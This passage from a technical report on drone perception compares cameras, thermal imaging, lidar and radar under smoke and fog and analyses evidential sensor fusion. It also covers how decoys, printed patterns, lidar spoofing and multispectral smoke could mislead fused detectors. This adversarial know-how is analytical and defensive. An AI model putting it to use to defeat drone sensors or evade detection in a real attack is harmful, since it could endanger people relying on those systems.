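Handing over to a human operator adds knowledge the software lacks, such as where the target was heading or that someone has just opened an umbrella. But the operator sees the same smoke on the screen and may select the wrong person when it clears. If the operator takes 5 seconds to respond, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres, so it should slow down or stop before handing over. It also needs a default action if the operator doesn't respond, such as retreating along its known path without choosing a new target.

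## Redundant sensors and sensor fusion

Software checks can stop a drone from acting on a bad image, but they cannot reveal what is behind smoke. A second sensor sometimes can, provided it still works when the camera fails. Having such a backup is called redundancy, and using software to combine the data or results of several sensors into one estimate is called fusion. In recent tests, a thermal camera and an ordinary one together missed fewer objects than either did alone. But those tests used the cameras to detect drones in the sky, nobody was attacking the cameras, and both often failed in the same frames.

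### What each extra sensor adds

The best recent evidence is for thermal cameras. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran detectors on paired colour and thermal videos of drones. Their score rewards accurate boxes and subtracts a penalty for missed drones. It was 0.604 with the thermal camera alone, 0.598 with the colour camera alone and 0.670 with both. The drone was visible only in the thermal picture in 4.6% of frames, and only in the colour picture in 0.26%.

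Thermal cameras have trouble when an object and its background are about equally warm, a condition called thermal crossover. Even the combined system scored only 0.463 in the hardest crossover videos, compared with 0.773 in the easiest. This could be a bigger problem for a drone looking down, because a sun-warmed road may be close to the temperature of the car on it.

In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) also got better results from infrared video than from colour. Tracking accuracy for very small drones was 80.7 out of 100 in infrared and 64.3 in colour. In *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities*, Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2022) tested an earlier ground-based system, whose thermal camera did about as well as a higher-resolution video camera. None of the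 three studies measured detection through smoke.

A second ordinary camera uses the same light as the first, so thick smoke blinds both. On a small drone the two lenses are only centimetres apart, so they see through almost the same part of the cloud. A camera on another drone could see around the smoke.

Short-wave infrared cameras record reflected light just beyond the visible range. Fine smoke should dim this light less than visible light, but there seem to be no measurements from a drone in smoke. Randieri, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aerial Autonomy Under Adversity* that an event camera outputs changes in brightness instead of whole frames. It works well with fast movement and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Smoke still removes contrast from its picture, and drifting smoke causes brightness changes that the camera also outputs.

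Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A pulse crosses the cloud twice, so at a transmittance of 0.37 no more than 14% of the light (0.37 × 0.37) survives the round trip. The particles also reflect some of the pulse. Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, tested two lidars in a garage, with a car 16 metres away and a truck 40 metres away. A thin dust cloud 6 metres from the sensors added some false points but left both vehicles detectable. A dense cloud produced a strong glare and hid both completely. The study describes the clouds only as low and high density, so it does not give the transmittance at which lidar fails.

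Ordinary smoke and fog barely weaken radar because its waves are much longer than smoke particles and fog droplets are wide. But radar gives a coarse picture, and Randieri and colleagues add that clutter and interference cause errors in cities. Svanström and colleagues left radar out of their final drone-detection system because its range was too short. Radar would have a longer range on a drone looking for cars, because range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. One small drone they used has a cross-section of 0.02 square metres. If a car's is 10 square metres, the same radar could detect the car from nearly five times as far away, although echoes from the ground would make it harder to pick out.

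The table compares the sensors. Apart from the results above, most entries follow from the physics and not from tests on a drone.

| Sensor | Smoke and fog | Decoys and printed patterns | Projected or dazzling light | Range, weight and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ordinary camera | Fails with the first | Same weakness, though two views can expose a flat picture | Same weakness; mismatched lights can create false obstacles | Light and cheap |
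| Thermal camera | Often works in fine smoke; thick fog can blind it | An unheated dummy looks cold; most printed patterns fade | Visible light has little effect | A person spotted small drones up to 100 m away on thermal video from the ground; tens of grams |
| Short-wave infrared camera | Probably better than an ordinary camera in fine smoke | Paint and cloth may look different from the real thing | Depends on how much infrared the light contains | No measured figures for a small drone |
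| Event camera | Loses contrast like an ordinary camera | Same outlines, so a similar weakness | Hard to saturate, but flicker causes many false signals | No measured figures for a small drone |
| Lidar | Thin dust left a car detectable at 16 m; dense dust hid it | Exposes flat pictures and false distances, but not full-size dummies | Visible patterns have little effect; laser pulses can deceive it | Detected a truck at 40 m in a garage; a common model weighs about 0.8 kg and uses about 8 W |
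| Radar | Works in ordinary smoke and fog | Wood and cloth reflect weakly; a metal dummy may look real | No effect | Coarse picture; too short a range for one ground team |

No trial seems to have put all six on the same drone. Some are too heavy for small drones. A 0.8-kilogram lidar weighs more than three times as much as a complete DJI Mini 4 Pro. Sharifi and colleagues say small drones cannot use many security methods designed for larger aircraft, partly because of their size, weight and power limits.

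A second camera also needs computing power. On a data-centre processor, Suttorp and colleagues' system processed about 80 images a second with one camera and about 40 pairs a second with two. The 10-watt onboard computer described earlier ran its lightest detector at 43.7 images a second. With two cameras, it would process about 22 pairs a second.

### Switching, merging features and merging decisions

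The simplest system uses one sensor at a time and switches when that sensor fails. Team CoSTAR's drones estimated their own position this way in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search underground. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software ran confidence checks on the data and the algorithms. If a check failed, it switched to the algorithm with the highest confidence.

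Switching keeps a bad sensor from degrading the result, but only if the software can identify which sensor is bad. Golovchits and colleagues tested this with quarter-second segments of video, sound and radio signals, which a system had to classify as "drone" or "no drone". When they added noise to the video and sound, software that temporarily left out any stream with high uncertainty reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 91.8%. Even without added noise, it left out the sound more than half of the time, and accuracy was 97.4% instead of 99.0%.

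Leaving streams out did not save time either, because the software had to process each stream before deciding whether to use it. A gentler setting raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but it was the best of 664 settings tried on the test data, so the gain is probably exaggerated.

Another approach merges raw data or features before detection, so faint clues can add up. Suppose a car stands out from the noise by 1.5 units in each of two pictures, and the detection threshold is 2 units. If the noise in the two pictures is independent, averaging them raises the car's margin to 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 units, which is enough to detect it.

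Merging two cameras' pictures works only if the software can match the pixels in one to those in the other. Suttorp and colleagues' colour frames (1920 × 1080 pixels) and thermal frames (640 × 512) were not aligned. The team therefore ran a separate detector on each and kept the box from whichever camera had the lower position uncertainty. On a drone, alignment also changes with distance, because the two lenses view the scene from slightly different places.

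Merging the sensors' decisions avoids the problem of aligning their data when the question is simple, such as whether a vehicle is present. Each sensor has its own detector, and software combines the detectors' outputs by averaging, voting or accepting a detection from any one of them. Developers can replace one sensor without retraining the other detectors. However, each detector discards faint clues before they can be combined with supporting evidence from the other sensors.

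The second approach did better in Golovchits and colleagues' tracking test. The original system, which merges features, scored 64.3 in the colour picture, while two versions that merged decisions scored 55.9 and 56.6. The team had also changed how the detectors calculate confidence, so the merging method may not explain the whole difference.

### Fusion that allows for ignorance

An ordinary classifier may output 0.5 because the evidence is evenly balanced or because it has no evidence. A fusion system should distinguish these cases so that it can ignore a camera blinded by smoke but still use one with a clear view of a half-hidden vehicle.

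Evidential fusion separates the two cases. For each class, such as "vehicle" or "empty road", the detector outputs an amount of evidence, e, which is zero or more. If E is the total evidence and K is the number of classes, then:

- belief in a class = e / (E + K)
- ignorance = K / (E + K)

The beliefs and the ignorance always add up to 1. A thermal detector with 18 units of evidence for a vehicle and none for empty road has a belief of 18/20, or 0.9, in the vehicle and an ignorance of 0.1. A camera that has collected no evidence has an ignorance of 1.

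Dempster's rule is the classic way to combine two such results. It first measures the conflict C by multiplying each belief of one sensor by the other's beliefs in different classes, and adding up the products. With b and u for the first sensor's belief and ignorance, and b′ and u′ for the second's:

- combined belief = (b b′ + b u′ + b′ u) / (1 − C)
- combined ignorance = u u′ / (1 − C)

The rule handles a blind camera well but a contradiction badly. Suttorp and colleagues used discounted belief fusion instead, which lowers both sensors' beliefs when they conflict. In its basic form, it multiplies every belief by 1 − C, moves the remainder to ignorance, and then takes a weighted average:

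- combined belief = (b u′ + b′ u) / (u + u′)
- combined ignorance = 2 u u′ / (u + u′)

The table works through two cases. The three numbers in each cell are belief in a vehicle, belief in empty road, and ignorance.

| Case | Camera | Thermal camera | Dempster's rule | Discounted fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke blinds the camera | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.82, 0, 0.18 |
| The sensors contradict each other | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.83 |

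In the case where the two sensors contradict each other, Dempster's rule gives the two classes equal belief and an ignorance of only 0.05, lower than either sensor had alone. A drone that relied only on the ignorance value would treat this result as well supported. Discounted fusion gives an ignorance of 0.83, which is a much better reason for the drone to stop.

The 2026 studies found no measurable advantage for either rule. In Suttorp and colleagues' test, discounting did not change the fusion results, because the conflict never exceeded about one ten-millionth. Drones were present in nearly every frame, and both detectors were usually almost certain of them. The system also counts a missed drone as ignorance rather than as evidence of empty sky, so one camera's miss cannot conflict with the other's detection. The test therefore shows almost nothing about how discounting would work when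 an attacker makes the sensors disagree.

Golovchits and colleagues compared Dempster's rule with plain averaging on the video, sound and radio segments. Dempster's rule was 97.5% accurate and averaging 97.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, since the 1,320 segments came from only 33 recordings. Training the detectors to output evidence did help, and with plain averaging they beat the best conventional system by 4.8 percentage points.

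In the main fusion tests, the ignorance value was no better at picking out wrong answers than an ordinary measure of how evenly the probabilities were split. Suttorp and colleagues also tested it as a predictor of misplaced boxes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.626, compared with 0.739 for the detectors' estimates of their own position errors.

### Dust and fog in the Subterranean Challenge

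The Subterranean Challenge, held from 2017 to 2021, tested drones and ground robots in conditions that degrade both camera and lidar data. Each team had an hour to search an unfamiliar course for objects and report their positions to within 5 metres. Mines contain fine dust that any movement stirs up, and damp caves produce fog. Petrlík and colleagues explain that fog droplets corrupt the readings of most sensors that use visible or near-infrared light, including many lidars.

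Their team, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, handled dust by filtering out weak lidar returns. A dust cloud usually reflects less light than a wall, so software can delete its returns before they appear on the map as obstacles. Without the filter, a drone could stop or turn back in front of a harmless cloud. The team reports that with the filter it needed no extra sensors, even in dense dust. The same method should remove fog where returns from droplets are also weaker than those from solid surfaces.

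The strength of a lidar return does not always distinguish particles from solid objects. Hadj-Bachir and colleagues note that a dark surface may return too little light for a lidar to detect. A filter that deletes weak returns could therefore delete a dark obstacle near the drone. In their garage test, dense dust returned a strong glare. Deleting that glare would clean up the map but would not reveal the car and truck behind the dust. The software should mark such a space as unknown, because treating it as empty could lead to a crash.

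The filter also did not help the cameras. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's drones used four colour cameras to look for objects, so a drone could locate the walls and still fail to detect a survivor through dust.

Team MARBLE at first relied on cameras to work out its robots' positions but switched to lidar because dust, reflections and poor light made the results unstable. Cameras can help lidar in a long, bare tunnel, where every stretch of wall has the same shape. However, Petrlík and colleagues report that adding camera data made the position estimate worse in whirling dust. Team Explorer's software gave each sensor less weight as its data deteriorated.

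### Why two sensors fail together

Redundancy looks most effective when each sensor fails for its own reasons. Suppose smoke makes a camera miss 60% of vehicles and a thermal camera miss 20%, and each gives a false alarm in 2% of empty views. If all these errors are independent, the results are:

| System | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60% | 2% |
| Thermal camera alone | 20% | 2% |
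| Accept a detection from either | 12% | 4% |
| Require a detection from both | 68% | 0.04% |

A rescue drone would normally accept a detection from either sensor, because a missed person may die and a false alarm only wastes a few minutes. A drone that could hurt someone should require detections from both, even though it would then find fewer than a third of the vehicles in this example.

Suppose thick fog disables both sensors in 10% of cases, and the earlier miss rates apply to the other 90%. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12 of the vehicles, or about 21%. Nearly half of those misses come from the fog. Halving each sensor's own miss rate would reduce the total only to about 13%, and no further reduction in those rates could bring it below 10%. Engineers call an event that disables several sensors at once a common-cause failure.

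The results of Suttorp and colleagues can be used to check roughly whether two detectors' misses are independent in practice. At the favourable end of their range, both detectors found a drone in 79.1% of test frames, only one did in 16.2%, and neither did in 4.7%. Since about 1.4% of frames contained no drone, both detectors missed a real drone in at least 3.3%. If misses were independent, that figure would be at most about 1.3%, however the single misses were divided between the cameras. The detectors therefore failed together at least twice as often as independence would predict, even without smoke or an attacker. This is likely because distant or partly hidden drones are hard to detect in either camera's picture.

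On frames without a drone, the combined system was right in only 69.3% of cases, compared with 89.1% for the thermal system and 94.4% for the colour system. Even if it had accepted every false detection from either camera, its error rate should have been at most 16.5%, the sum of the two single systems' rates, but it was 30.7%. The study may have scored each system against different labels, because a drone is sometimes visible to only one camera. The result suggests that combining the cameras may increase false alarms, but there were too few empty frames to estimate the rate reliably.

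Golovchits and colleagues found that their fused system classified about 97% of segments correctly when the video and sound were noisy but the radio signal was clean. When every stream was degraded, accuracy fell to 65.7% with averaging and 63.9% with Dempster's rule, close to the 63.6% that a program would have scored by always answering "drone".

Fog may have made visual and thermal cameras fail together at London's Gatwick Airport, where drone sightings halted flights for 36 hours and led to more than 1,000 cancellations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* cites an account that dense fog and light rain or drizzle made both types of camera much less effective. The account is second-hand and gives no detection rates, but it fits the physics of fog described earlier.

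Bright light can also disable two sensing methods at once, as it probably did in the DoubleStar tests on Intel's RealSense camera, which combines stereo vision with an infrared pattern. On a small drone, the sensors may share a battery, a computer and a camera mount, and a fault in any of these can affect them all.

### Smoke that covers several bands

A drone can often see through ordinary smoke by using a sensor that works at a longer wavelength. Military developers are trying to counter this with clouds that block several wavelength bands at once.

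The US Army's Screening Obscuration Module shows the change. A video that the military's media service posted under the title DVIDS's *Screening Obscuration Module* (2026) was filmed in 2019 and describes a portable device that hides troops in visible and near-infrared light. Thermal cameras and radar lie outside those bands. A later Army request to industry, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army looking for multispectral smoke screen to hide warfighters*, asks for a system that one soldier can carry and that works in four ranges:

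- ultraviolet, visible and near-infrared light, up to 1.2 micrometres
- mid-wave infrared, from 3 to 5 micrometres
- long-wave infrared, from 8 to 12 micrometres
- radar, from 1 to 10 millimetres

These ranges cover ordinary and thermal cameras, many lidars and the radars common in cars, which use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. The request leaves out wavelengths between 1.2 and 3 micrometres, where short-wave infrared cameras and some lidars work. That gap may not help a drone much, because a cloud that blocks shorter and longer wavelengths would probably also dim those in between.

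The request states an aim, and there is little evidence that anyone has met it. In August 2026 the Army tested an obscurant from a version of this module, and it reduced the radar signatures of fixed targets. But the New Atlas report of 29 October does not give the cloud's transmittance in each band, so it is impossible to tell whether the cloud would blind a camera, a thermal camera and a radar at the same time. A cloud may block one band strongly and another weakly, and its particles may settle or spread out at different rates.

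Even so, the test weakens a common argument for radar. Radar works in accidental smoke and in most fog, so it remains a good choice for firefighters and rescue teams. But it may fail together with the camera against an opponent who knows that the drone carries radar.

### Misleading a fused system through one sensor

An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. If one produces a false result with enough confidence, fusion can pass the error on.

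Dempster's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a thermal camera gives a belief of 0.9 in a vehicle, with an ignorance of 0.1. A pattern misleads the ordinary camera's detector, which gives a belief of 0.998 in empty road, with an ignorance of 0.002. The combined belief is 0.98 for empty road and 0.02 for a vehicle, with an ignorance of only 0.002. The thermal camera's correct result has little effect because the misled detector reported much more evidence. With discounted fusion, the ignorance would be about 0.90, and a cautiously programmed drone would stop.

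Suttorp and colleagues' system would react differently, because it treats a missing detection as a lack of information. If a pattern made only the ordinary camera miss a vehicle, the system would rely on the thermal result. This protects against hiding but makes decoys easier to use, since a confident false detection from one camera is enough when the other finds nothing. Developers cannot avoid this trade-off by choosing a better formula. They have to decide whether a missing detection means that nothing is there or provides no information, and the right answer depends on whether the view is clear.

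Systems that merge features may have a less visible weakness, because training sets the weight of each sensor, usually with all of them working normally. If the colour camera best identified an object's class in training, the model may keep relying on it after a printed pattern has made it unreliable. Golovchits and colleagues saw a related failure without any attacker. A fusion model that had learned how much weight to give each stream scored only 61.4% on the noisy video, sound and radio segments, less than a program that always answered "drone". They treat this result only as a warning, and it does not show how often fused models would fail under attack.

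Lidar can also be deceived. One of the studies in the previous section used false lidar returns in the real world to shift the boxes around other vehicles, which misled a car's prediction of where they would go. A drone that trusts lidar over its camera whenever the two disagree would give such an attacker more influence. Slowing down and looking again from another position is a safer response to a strong disagreement.

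Some cross-checks are harder to defeat because the second sensor measures a different property. A lidar or radar measures distance directly, so it could expose the false distance that a drone infers from FlyTrap's shrunken box. The attacker would then have to falsify both the picture and the distance reading, and make the two errors agree.

### No direct test against a single camera

Nobody appears to have published a trial that attacks a flying drone relying on a single camera and then repeats the attack on the same drone using fused sensors. Suttorp and colleagues compared one camera with two on the same videos, but nobody had tried to deceive the cameras, and the system did not control a drone. Golovchits and colleagues added artificial noise to recordings, which is closer to sensor failure than to an attack.

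The FlyTrap flights come closest to an in-flight comparison of drones with and without obstacle sensors. The HoverAir X1, which has none, usually came within half a metre of the umbrella, while the DJI Mini 4 Pro, which has cameras for detecting obstacles, never came that close. The extra sensors may explain the difference, but the two drones also started at different distances and used different tracking software. Because the Mini 4 Pro's obstacle sensors are also cameras, the flights do not show what a lidar or thermal camera would add.

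Suitable recordings of smoke may already exist. DVIDS's *Army Engineers Provide Obscurant Expertise to Marine Corps* describes a 2022 test in which US Army engineers tried ways to hide a vehicle from attack from above. Drones recorded the smoke from overhead, and the engineers planned to compare its effect in visible and infrared light. The account gives no results, and the test was meant to evaluate the smoke rather than a detector. If the Army kept matching visible and infrared video of the vehicle, researchers could run a detector on each and on both together, and count how often the second camera found what the first had missed.
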